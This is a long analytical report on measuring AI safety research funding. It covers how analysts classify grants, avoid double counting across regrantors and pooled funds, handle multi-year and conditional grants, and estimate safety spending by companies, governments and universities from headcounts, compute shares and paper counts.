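Funders also file grants under their own programmes, and can put similar grants in different ones. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists a $625,000 grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Good Ventures lists the $2.16 million general support grant from 2024 under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although the two entries describe FAR.AI's work in the same words. Open Philanthropy also filed an early $280,000 grant for the FAR Labs office under AI, and a later $1.7 million grant for the same office under capacity building. An analyst who downloaded only the AI programme's grants could think Open Philanthropy had stopped supporting the office.

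The sums are large enough to affect a map of the field. Capacity building also includes the MATS grants and $1.8 million for events and outreach (Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building*). Together with FAR.AI's general support and office space, these come to $8.0 million from 2024. That is more than a quarter of the $28 million that *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found for technical safety that year. The analysis looked only at the AI programme, and a commenter pointed out that it left out this kind of fieldbuilding.

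Adding the other programme in full would overcorrect. Open Philanthropy also used capacity building money for a biosecurity course in Cambridge. Its successor, Coefficient Giving, has an equivalent fund that supports the effective altruism movement and careers across several kinds of risk, according to *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts the public grants of both this fund and Coefficient Giving's AI fund, so its figure includes AI fieldbuilding but also some money that has little to do with AI. An accurate figure would require reading the entries one by one.

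People disagree about whether evaluations are safety research at all. Testing whether a model can help make a weapon measures a danger without making the model any safer, but a developer who doesn't know about the danger is unlikely to do anything about it. The same analysis of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants put 68% of the money under evaluations and benchmarks, so leaving them out would cut the total from $28 million to about $9 million. The Shallow Review gives evaluations their own top-level section but leaves out tests of general capability. Any of these choices can be defended, but a reader can't compare two totals without knowing which evaluations each one includes.

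Research on robustness, meaning how well a system handles unusual or hostile inputs, is similarly hard to classify. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort each of 69,290 conference papers into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability or general machine learning. Silva defines safety as work on highly capable systems, and reliability as "robustness, uncertainty, and explanation for narrow or deployed models". Under these definitions, safety made up 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, and its share would have been larger if it had included some of the reliability papers. Silva calls the definitions the study's main design decision, because the model did not generate its own definition of safety.

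The same boundary between safety and reliability research would affect how grants are classified. For example, FAR.AI funds the Berkeley project on superhuman chess and Go systems, through a regrant, as safety research. A strict reading of Silva's definitions would count the project as reliability research because those systems are narrow. A funder who wanted to know whether academics were neglecting robustness could therefore reach opposite conclusions from two careful maps with different boundaries.

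Categories also overlap within safety. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, a 2025 call for proposals in technical AI safety, describes 21 research areas. One is "interpretability benchmarks", which an analyst could file under interpretability or evaluations. Another is backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Open Philanthropy especially wanted ways to detect them while a model is running. A team might do this by monitoring the model's internal activity, which is a separate area on the list.

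The funder's own labels don't fully settle which agenda a grant paid for, because applicants have a reason to pick some labels over others. Open Philanthropy starred its favourite research areas and told applicants who were considering several areas to choose a starred one if possible. A project that fits both a starred and an unstarred area will therefore tend to appear under the starred one, and a map based on applicants' labels would overstate how much funding went to work in the starred areas.

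Other category schemes are much finer. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked researchers about priorities in AI reliability and security, used 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. Schemes also change over time. In 2024 the Shallow Review's main division was between controlling models and understanding them, but in 2025 the editors switched to whether researchers look inside a model or study it only from outside. They warn that the new taxonomy is specific to that year. An analyst comparing years has to sort the older grants again under the new scheme, or an agenda could seem to grow just because the editors moved work into it.

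### How analysts sort grants, and how often they disagree

The quickest way to sort grants is by title. The 2024 Open Philanthropy analysis sorted most of them this way in a few hours, and says it definitely contains errors. Titles can omit a second purpose, as with the University of Texas grant. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* describes a $1,433,000 grant that also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness, which neither the title nor the purpose line mentions.

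Sometimes a grant's summary doesn't identify the research agenda. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Alignment Research Projects (2024)* records $680,000 for "several AI alignment research projects" by independent researchers mentored by Ethan Perez, but doesn't name the agenda or the researchers.

Sorting by the recipient's website, as the SFF analyst did, gives more context and is probably better for grants called "General support". But a website describes what an organisation does now, which may not be what it did with an old grant. With this problem in mind, the SFF analyst looked only at the last two years of work. The legal recipient can also differ from the group that does the research. SFF recommended $593,000 for the Eisenstat Research Program, half of it through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half through Ashgro, a charity that receives money for many separate projects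 on SFF's list. Someone who started from a tax return and looked up those two organisations could easily assign the money to the wrong research.

A language model makes it practical to sort thousands of entries by their full summaries instead of their titles. The Shallow Review tried this with more than 3,000 links to papers and posts. It found that the model's sorting had systematic omissions, so it used the model only as a cautious first filter and classified what remained by hand. It also had a model revise its taxonomy to fit the papers, but didn't rate the results highly. These were 2025 models sorting research rather than grants, and newer ones may well do better.

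Medical researchers have measured this kind of error on real grants. *National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research* (Coute, Toy and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends on dangerous blood clots in veins, which isn't one of the agency's reporting categories. The researchers searched the NIH's database for related terms and gave each grant's abstract to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with written rules for deciding whether the grant counted. Two people then applied the same rules to the 163 grants from 2015.

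Coute and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two people had a kappa of 0.95, which fell to 0.71 when the model was included as a third coder. If 0.71 is roughly the average of the three pairs, the model's kappa with each person was about 0.6. The model counted about half of the 2015 grants as clot research, so chance would produce agreement about half the time. A kappa of 0.6 therefore means that the model and a person disagreed on roughly one grant in five, compared with about one in forty for the two people.

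People also agree closely on yes-or-no questions in other studies. In *Mapping public health research across the National Institute for Health Research 2006–2013*, two people judged whether each of 200 British projects was public health research. They disagreed on six, for a kappa of 0.94, even though one of them had no expertise in public health. But this shows only that both could follow the same rules, and the researchers noted that the rules represented their own views and that no universally recognised criteria existed. Two analysts could agree almost perfectly on which AI grants are "safety" under one definition, and a third using a different definition could still get a very different total.

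Sorting grants into several categories seems to be harder. *NIH Investment in HIV and Implementation Science* reports agreement between 78% and 100% across seven categories, even after the coders had practised on 15 awards, discussed every disagreement and added detail to their rules. A single analyst who quickly sorts AI grants into twenty agendas should expect less reliable results.

Neither the SFF breakdown nor the Open Philanthropy one reports a second coder, so we don't know how often another person would have classified the grants the same way. Two people could check this by separately sorting the largest grants, since one mistake about a $2.6 million computing grant matters more than fifty mistakes about $20,000 grants. Agreement would still be weak evidence where the entries are short, because two careful coders who read only "General support" would just be making the same guess.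 Coute and colleagues excluded any grant without an abstract because they had no way to classify it, and the same rule would exclude most of SFF's 2025 grants.

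## Why do the totals from different funders not add up?

Two analysts who agreed about the purpose of every grant could still get different totals, because a grant's reported size depends on who reports it and when. Funders count money at different points between a donor's decision and a researcher's salary. Adding up their published figures can therefore count the same dollar twice or include dollars that nobody ever paid.

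### Money that passes through a second funder

Suppose funder A gives $20 million directly to researchers and $10 million to funder B. B regrants $8 million to researchers and keeps $2 million for running costs or later grants. If both publish their grants, the lists add up to $38 million (20 + 10 + 8), but only $28 million reached researchers. An analyst can get the right figure by subtracting transfers between funders:

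money reaching researchers = all listed grants − grants from one listed funder to another

In the example, that gives $38 million − $10 million = $28 million, which is the total if the question is how much researchers received. If the question is how much donors gave, the total is the $30 million that A gave away. The $38 million figure is wrong in both cases.

It's better to delete A's gift to B than B's grants, because B's entries describe the research and nobody can tell which of B's grants A's money paid for.

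Double counting was a risk with the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which got about 40% of its funding from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and $3.1 million from it in 2023. The LTFF made $6.67 million in grants in 2023, and one analyst estimated that $4.3 million of this was for AI safety. The same analyst charted yearly giving by the major funders and subtracted Open Philanthropy's gifts to the LTFF from Open Philanthropy's total. Otherwise, the chart would have counted as much as $3.1 million twice in 2023. That is little next to the $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety that year, but it is 72% of the LTFF's estimated AI safety grants, so it would matter a lot to anyone studying funding for small projects.

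The correction is harder when the second funder does other things too. BlueDot Impact trains people to work on AI safety and started making grants at scale in 2026. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million in 2025 as general support for three years, and by November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million. Deleting the $25.6 million would also delete money that BlueDot spends on its courses. Leaving it in could double-count up to $9.15 million, the total BlueDot granted. Almost all of those grants date from 2026, so the overlap could be millions of dollars in a map of both years, but there would be hardly any in a map of 2025 alone.

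Some money goes through more than two funders. When the LTFF closed, it set aside about $0.9 million to start its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, and about $2.8 million for existing applicants and projects, mostly through the shared platform Lightcone Commons. A dollar that Open Philanthropy gave the LTFF could therefore be counted three times: in Open Philanthropy's database, as the LTFF's gift to the new fund, and as a grant from the new fund.

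Manifund says that money counted twice in its table of funders shouldn't change the overall picture much. That seems right for 2025, when the $1.75 million that AISTOF gave through Manifund was about 0.3% of the table's total, although it was 29% of Manifund's row. The overlap could be larger in 2026, because Dustin Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. If Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion includes that money, the two funders' rows overlap by $29 million.

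A donor and its adviser can also both report the same grant. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research for work with outside researchers, and Good Ventures lists it too. Anyone combining the two organisations' databases would need to remove such duplicates. This is fairly easy when both use the same description, but most donors don't publish a database. Coefficient Giving directed over $200 million in 2025 for donors other than Good Ventures, and those donors may report the money as their own giving. Longview Philanthropy's clients may do the same with the gifts it recommends.

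### Pooled funds

In a pooled fund, several funders contribute money and one organisation chooses the grants. Each funder can truthfully announce that it supports the whole fund, so an analyst who checks the funders' websites can find the same total many times.

The UK's Alignment Project is a large example of a joint fund that could be counted more than once. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists 15 partners, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The project started with over £15 million in July 2025 and grew to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. If an analyst credited each partner with the full £27 million, the total would be £405 million.

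UK AISI gives the share of only one partner, OpenAI, so an analyst who wants totals by funder has to put about £21 million in a separate row. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's gift. UK AISI also lists Renaissance as a partner, but it's unclear whether Renaissance contributed any money of its own.

The £27 million is the size of the whole fund, and the grants made so far may add up to less. UK AISI announced 60 projects and planned another round for the summer. An analyst should therefore count either the contributions to the fund or its grants to researchers, but not both.

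The AI Safety Fund has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Frontier Model Forum reports that the fund had over $10 million from its four founding companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) and from philanthropic partners that include Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute managed the fund until announcing in 2025 that it was closing, and then the Forum took over. Someone looking for the fund's grants may therefore have to search under both managers' names as well as the fund's own.

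Pooling also makes recipients look less dependent on a few donors than they are. FAR.AI lists the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as three separate supporters. But Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, both contributed to the AI Safety Fund.

### Grants that last several years

In 2021 Open Philanthropy made a grant of about $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. A database normally puts the whole amount in the year of the award. An analyst could instead spread it evenly over the five years:

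| Year | Booked at once | Spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $11.0M | $2.2M |
| 2022 | $0 | $2.2M |
| 2023 | $0 | $2.2M |
| 2024 | $0 | $2.2M |
| 2025 | $0 | $2.2M |

Both columns add up to $11 million, but in the first, support for the centre seems to disappear in 2022. The analyst who charted the major funders' giving attributed much of the variation in Open Philanthropy's yearly totals to large grants like this one. A peak in such a chart may just mean that several multi-year grants came up for renewal in the same year.

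Counting a whole grant in the year it is awarded is better for studying a funder's decisions, because it shows when the funder chose to spend. To work out how many people an agenda can employ, it is better to spread the grant over the years it covers. The first column would mislead a funder looking for organisations short of money in 2022, since the centre still had four years of support.

Spreading a grant over several years requires an assumption about how fast the recipient spends it. The table's figures are based on equal spending from January 2021, but a growing organisation usually spends less at first, and few grants start in January. Some commitments don't have a fixed length. The German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million to the GTR AI Safety Fund over three to seven years, or roughly €7 million to €17 million a year.

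Recording the full value of a multi-year grant at once can also hide growth. Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data and forecasts about AI, and says this is more than double its support over the previous four years. Average yearly support rose from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million, more than 2.6 times the earlier level.

If a funder switches all its grants in a field from one year to two, its commitments to that field double in the year of the switch, even though its grantees have no more to spend each year. Coefficient Giving committed slightly more in August 2026 than in all of 2025, and its recent large grants to Redwood and Epoch cover two and three years respectively. Some of the growth in its commitments may come from longer grants, but outsiders can't work out how much unless it publishes the length of every grant.

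### Recommended, committed or paid

Funders also report grants at different stages. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes and approved grant agreements worth over $750 million, but had paid out just under $200 million. Manifund took these figures from the news site Inside Philanthropy, which also noted that the foundation counts approved agreements towards its goal of $1 billion in a year. Comparing the foundation's approvals with another funder's payments would overstate the foundation's relative spending almost fourfold.

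Recommendations can change before anyone pays them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund first reported $64.58 million in recommendations from its 2026 main round, and two weeks later the figure was $63.13 million. The fund withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, which may explain part of the drop.

Even one funder's totals can disagree. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025, but the database of its main AI fund lists only $324.3 million for that year, across all the fund's work. Manifund takes this as a sign that the database is incomplete. Some of the gap could also come from fieldbuilding grants that Coefficient Giving files under its fund for catastrophic risks, or commitments it dates to a different year in the database.

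Conditional grants are even harder to count. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution has a $108 million base and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant was still missing from the funder's database in November 2026. The sensible entry is a range from $108 million to $160 million, with a note that neither figure records a payment. Using $160 million assumes that Resolution will find enough good researchers, and whether it can is one of the things a funder studying the field would want to know. Some of the base will also be counted a second time when Resolution regrants it.

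*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announces commitments, and almost all of the money may come from one funder. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, a copy of the funder's record, shows that Open Philanthropy recommended $28,675,000 over three years in September 2025, for purposes that closely match those in the announcement. That grant is about 96% of $30 million, though its share is smaller if FAR.AI raised well over that amount.

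The grants in the database already include most of the announced $30 million, so an analyst who added the two together would count that money twice. Spreading FAR.AI's $28.7 million evenly over three years from September 2025 gives about $3.2 million in 2025, $9.6 million in each of 2026 and 2027, and $6.4 million in 2028.

### The two figures for Redwood Research

The $36 million and the more than $70 million reported for Redwood are almost certainly separate grants. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that Redwood received the $36 million in November 2025. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that its grantmakers had "recently" recommended more than $70 million "over the next two years". Redwood had received the $36 million ten months earlier, so it can't be the first year's share of the larger grant.

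The two grants add up to at least $106 million. Redwood could receive less, because the newer grant is a recommendation and might replace any part of the older one that Coefficient Giving hasn't paid yet. An analyst should enter them as two grants, one received in 2025 and one recommended in 2026, and change the second if the database later shows something different.

Redwood's older grants are also hard to compare. Open Philanthropy lists four grants from 2021 as a single entry of $9.42 million, without giving the period they cover. In 2022 it recommended $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7.1 million a year. Redwood's yearly support therefore fell if the 2021 grants covered one year, but rose if they covered two.

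### Grants that failed with their funder

The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, opened in February 2022 and shut down that November, when FTX went bankrupt. Some grantees never got the money it had promised, and others had to return what they had received.

One estimate of the fund's AI safety giving is about $20 million for February to June 2022. Another, from the fund's own grants database, is $32 million and includes grants up to the start of August. If both used the same definition of AI safety, the fund must have given about $12 million in July, three times its earlier monthly average. That is possible, but the two estimates may also count different grants.

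The analyst who estimated $32 million counted grants only up to 1 August because recipients had to return many of the donations they received after 11 August, three months before the bankruptcy filing. This cutoff excludes most of the returned money but does not exclude earlier grants that FTX had promised and not yet paid, so the analyst accepted that $32 million could be an overestimate. One of the largest earlier grants was $5 million for the research organisation Ought to build Elicit, an AI research assistant. If the fund had paid only half of it, that grant alone would make the estimate $2.5 million too high.

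An archived copy of the database is still online, so people can check what the fund promised. To find out what it paid, they would have to go through the recipients' accounts or the bankruptcy records. They would also need to check whether another funder had replaced an unpaid FTX grant, because a list of commitments would then show two grants for work that only one funder paid for.

### Exchange rates and financial years

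Currency conversion usually causes smaller errors. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a July 2024 grant of £245,895 to a programme that trains engineers for alignment work, converted at about $1.29 to the pound. Another Longterm Wiki page converts the programme's next grant, £845,790 in January 2025, at about $1.23. At the earlier rate, the second grant would have been worth about $58,000 more.

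The choice of exchange rate can change a large fund's total by more than a small funder's whole budget. The Alignment Project's £27 million is worth $36 million at the rate OpenAI used for its gift, about $1.34 to the pound, but $33 million at the rate from January 2025. The $3 million difference is more than twice what the LTFF gave in 2025. An analyst can avoid most of this discrepancy by keeping the original amount next to the converted one and using the rate from the date of each grant.

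Differences between funders' financial years affect their totals more when giving changes quickly. The British government's year runs from April to March, while most philanthropic totals in this field are for calendar years. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. If it gave at a steady rate within each of those years but reported from April to March, its total for 2025–26 would be about $513 million. The change in reporting period alone would make that total 46% higher than its figure for calendar 2025.

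## What is known about safety research paid for by companies, governments and universities?

Every figure so far has come from grants, which either the giver or the recipient usually publishes. When Anthropic pays its own employee to study interpretability, there is no outside recipient, and the company's accounts combine the researcher's salary, computing and share of the office rent with the same costs for everyone else. A government institute that employs its own researchers leaves no grant record either, and neither does a university that pays a professor who works on safety.

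Companies make some grants for outside research. In December 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million for work on topics such as interpretability. But counting only these grants would miss what companies spend on their own safety teams.

### Estimating company spending from staff numbers

In 2023, the analyst who charted the major funders' yearly giving also estimated what four companies spent on safety research. The analyst asked what each company's safety team would cost if it were a nonprofit like Redwood Research:

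yearly safety spending = safety staff × average salary × 2

The analyst doubled the salary as a rule of thumb, because an employee costs more than their pay. Payroll taxes, health insurance and pensions add about 30%, and offices, travel and computing add more. According to tax returns, total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and 3.3 times at Redwood.

| Company | Safety staff | Median salary | Cost per person | Yearly safety spending |
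|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6M–$15M |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9M–$20M |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2M–$32M |
| Conjecture, a safety start-up | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2M–$5.5M |

The best estimate for all four together was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. Anthropic's row doesn't quite follow the formula, which would give $720,000 (twice $360,000). Correcting this would add about $3 million for a team of 25.

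The range for the total is narrower than the $12 million to $73 million you get by adding up the four lower figures and the four upper figures. The analyst combined the ranges in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that draws random values from each one, and all four companies rarely come out high in the same draw. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated, but if doubling the salary is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction for every company. The total would be about $53 million with Redwood's ratio of 3.3 and about $26 million with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 1.6. Uncertainty about this ratio alone therefore covers most of the published range, even if the staff numbers are exactly right.

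The staff numbers are even less certain. For three of the four companies, the upper figure is four times the lower one. The numbers also depend on who counts as safety staff. The analyst listed DeepMind as having 1,722 employees, of whom at most 20 worked on safety. The safety count would probably have been much larger if it had included everyone who improves a model's behaviour through further training, which the Shallow Review calls iterative alignment.

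The method also leaves out most of the computing. It includes only as much as a nonprofit would buy, but companies that train the largest models can give their safety researchers far more. The analyst acknowledged that this probably made the estimate too low.

### What Anthropic's computing figures add

Better evidence has since appeared for one company, Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes three measurements that AI companies could share with the public, including how a company divides its computing between uses. Anthropic chose this measurement partly because computing is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and development (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

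Anthropic measured its own computing use for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. About 6% of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. The share was about 12% for the research and development that AI systems carried out.

An analyst can turn the 6% into a rough dollar figure:

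safety computing = all computing spending × research share × safety share of research

*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, which includes the week in July. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate of about 60% for the research share in 2025. Multiplying $10 billion by 60% and then by 6% gives $360 million for the quarter.

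That is slightly more than the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2025. It is also more than eleven times the 2023 estimate for four companies over a whole year.

The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The research share may have changed since 2025. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, as Gan summarises it, implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more covers research, model development, internal use and free users, so research alone could be well below or somewhat above 60%. A research share of 50% would make the estimate $300 million, and a share of 73% would make it $438 million.

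The 6% figure is also uncertain because it comes from a single week and relies on what Gan calls best-effort labels. Anthropic considers it conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities, as well as separate computing for safety classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. The calculation also assumes that safety researchers' computing costs as much per unit as everyone else's, which may be wrong if they use older chips.

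Even if the true share was only 3%, Anthropic would have spent $180 million on safety computing in three months, more than three times the top of the range for all four companies in the whole of 2023. Some of the difference is growth, since Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023. But if the same shares had applied then, safety computing would have cost about $16 million, roughly as much as the headcount method gives for Anthropic's whole safety team. The method may therefore have missed about half of Anthropic's safety spending even in the year it was designed for.

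Nobody can estimate spending on safety salaries in the same way without knowing how many people work on safety. Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at about $9.7 billion, but couldn't separate staff costs from other costs. At the 2023 figure of $600,000 per person, 500 safety staff would cost $300 million a year. Safety computing at the third-quarter rate would cost more than $1.4 billion a year. Salaries have probably risen, but Anthropic would need a very large safety team for staff to cost more than computing.

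Headcounts are also becoming a worse guide to how much research is done. By Anthropic's measure, its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. As AI systems take over more of the work, the cost moves from salaries to computing. A safety team could double its research without hiring anyone, and the headcount method would show no change.

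Computing has the opposite problem, because it measures little of the work done by people. IT之家 reports Anthropic's warning that safety research usually needs less computing than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't measure the company's overall effort on safety. Twenty people working on alignment theory might use almost no computing, while one large interpretability experiment could use a lot. The figure also isn't divided by research agenda, so a funder can conclude that Anthropic spends heavily on safety but can't tell whether interpretability or AI control gets most of the money.

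Anthropic's ordinary accounts probably can't provide that breakdown. According to its filing, the company plans and assesses computing "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No comparable figure for safety's share seems to exist for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three quarters of OpenAI's computing spending in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these don't separate safety from other research. Applying Anthropic's 6% to OpenAI would assume that the two companies give safety the same priority, and whether they do is one of the things a funding map is meant to show.

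In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to superalignment, its name for the problem of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. To check the pledge, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had secured by that date, how much its alignment researchers used each year, and which projects it counted. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team in May 2024.

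The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount of computing at a company that was growing fast. Josh You puts the growth in OpenAI's computing spending at threefold a year. If its total computing grew at that rate and it reserved a fifth of its 2023 chips for alignment for four years, alignment's share would have fallen to about 7% in the second year and below 1% in the fourth.

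### Whether better company accounts would help

Some researchers want companies to publish more about their computing so that governments can check whether they are slowing down. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company keep a database of all the computing it uses. Each entry would record hours of chip use and details such as the type of work. The company would classify the work as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals.

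These accounts would be a big improvement for tracing safety money, but they might not be precise enough. Dean and Larsen think the basic version would be too easy to cheat, and that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's computing, the error would be larger than Anthropic's entire safety share. Safety took 6% of Anthropic's research computing, or about 4% of all its computing if research took 60% of the total.

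The definitions could also make the accounts less useful to funders. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest rules for deciding what counts as capabilities work. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities than let a company relabel capabilities work as something else. That makes sense for enforcing a slowdown, but it would make safety spending look too small.

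Their rules also treat work that needs little computing as negligible. This hardly affects a limit on total computing, but a whole agenda, such as alignment theory, can need very little computing, so a funder would need a second set of accounts that includes staff.

### Counting papers instead

Without accounts, researchers have used companies' publications instead. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They went through the companies' websites by hand and searched an online archive for papers with safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts and assigned each of the 80 relevant papers to the category that fitted best.

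Almost two fifths of the papers (31) were about enhancing human feedback, which means finding better ways to train models on people's judgements. Another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The other 11 papers fell into five categories. One of these papers was about model organisms of misalignment, which are models researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on multi-agent safety (risks from interactions between AI systems) or on controlling untrusted AIs.

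Paper counts can show what a company's researchers are working on, which the computing figures can't, but they don't show what the work cost. Estimating spending by multiplying a company's safety budget by each category's share of papers assumes that every paper costs the same. A paper that required training many large models would count no more than one that two people wrote with almost no computing. Small categories are also unreliable because each paper is more than 1% of the total, and two more papers on model organisms would have tripled that category.

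Much of the research never becomes a paper. Delaney and colleagues point out that a company may keep a result to itself because publishing it would help competitors or foreign governments, or because nobody wants to write it up. Secrecy also varies by subject, because interpretability research is fairly safe to publish, while some research on adversarial robustness could help attackers defeat a model's defences. Paper counts therefore probably overstate the share of work on interpretability and understate the share on robustness.

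An error in the search code excluded some relevant papers from the study's first version, and the team had to issue a correction. They could fix it because they had published their code and list of papers, which also lets anyone check how they classified each paper.

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also considered whether concern for its reputation, likely regulation or the chance to make its products more useful would lead a company to do each kind of research. Training on human feedback makes chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend users, so companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. The researchers found weaker incentives for model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (building systems that are safe from the start, for example with formal proofs). They concluded that these three might progress slowly without outside funding.

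This is more useful to a funder than the paper counts alone, because a category with few papers could have plenty of unpublished work. But it relies on the researchers' judgement about companies' motives, and the papers are more than two years old.

Changes in a company's share of safety papers are even harder to interpret. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), which compares companies' publications with their reputations for caring about safety, found a clear decline in the safety share of Anthropic's publications. But it acknowledges that the rest of the company may have started publishing more. If a company publishes 20 safety papers out of 40 in one year and 20 out of 80 the next, the share falls from 50% to 25% although its safety team has published just as much. The number of safety papers is a better sign of what happened to the team than the share.

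### Governments

Research spending by government safety institutes is hard to trace for the same reason as spending by companies. The UK AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government announced in April 2023 with £100 million. The taskforce was also meant to work on international coordination and regulation, so not all of that money can count as technical research. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the standards agency NIST. An analyst with the full budget of either institute would still need to know how its staff divide their time between inventing new tests, running existing ones and advising officials.

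The institute's grants are easier to trace than its own research. The Alignment Project, a pooled fund it runs, chose 60 of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI published the full list of recipients and described three of the projects. In one, economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. In another, physicists at Stanford will try to make the results of training more predictable. A search for "AI safety" in a general research database could easily miss both projects, so the list is valuable even though much of the fund's money comes from companies and philanthropies.

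Two other British public bodies contribute to the fund: UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funding agency, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious, high-risk research. ARIA also runs its own safety programme, Safeguarded AI. UK AISI doesn't say how much of the £27 million comes from either body.

Most public research money comes through much broader programmes. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI. The priority areas included health, defence, agriculture and the creative industries, along with "responsible and trustworthy AI". The bounds described earlier put technical safety's share between nothing and £117 million. The list of centres would narrow that range, but an analyst would need to look at individual students' projects to get a good estimate.

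The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave a much clearer figure when it announced a programme specifically for AI safety research, worth $10 million in each of 2023 and 2024. The NSF invited proposals for better ways to monitor AI systems, make them cope with unexpected conditions and work out their internal logic, so nearly all of the money probably counts as technical safety funding. Universities and other American nonprofits could apply.

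Even this programme wasn't entirely government money, as Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the $20 million.

The NSF's safety programme, at $10 million a year, is also small compared with the agency's ordinary spending on computer science, about $1 billion a year. If only 1% of that ordinary spending went to robustness or interpretability, it would equal the safety programme's budget. The NSF publishes those grants, but an analyst would have to decide which ones were safety research.

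### Universities

The same problem affects estimates of what universities contribute. The analyst behind the headcount method estimated that academia contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year to AI safety, a roughly 290-fold range.

The gap is due partly to missing data and partly to whom each figure counts. The lower figure counts only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to help others and supplied much of the field's early funding. The upper figure also includes everyone else, including many academics who study how to make models transparent, robust or safe to train by trial and error but have never described their work as AI safety. Whether they count depends on how the analyst defines safety.

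Suppose two analysts know that 1,000 academics work on robustness and that each costs $100,000 a year. If one thinks 1% of the work is relevant to advanced AI and the other thinks half of it is, the first will estimate $1 million in spending and the second $50 million. More detailed university accounts wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is about how much of the work is relevant.

It is reasonable to argue for a high figure because academia is so large that its contribution could be substantial even after heavily discounting research only loosely related to safety. Academia contributed about as much as the effective altruism movement, according to one earlier estimate based on this argument. But it is hard to choose such a large discount precisely. Counting 2% of the work instead of 1% doubles the result, and there is little evidence for choosing between them.

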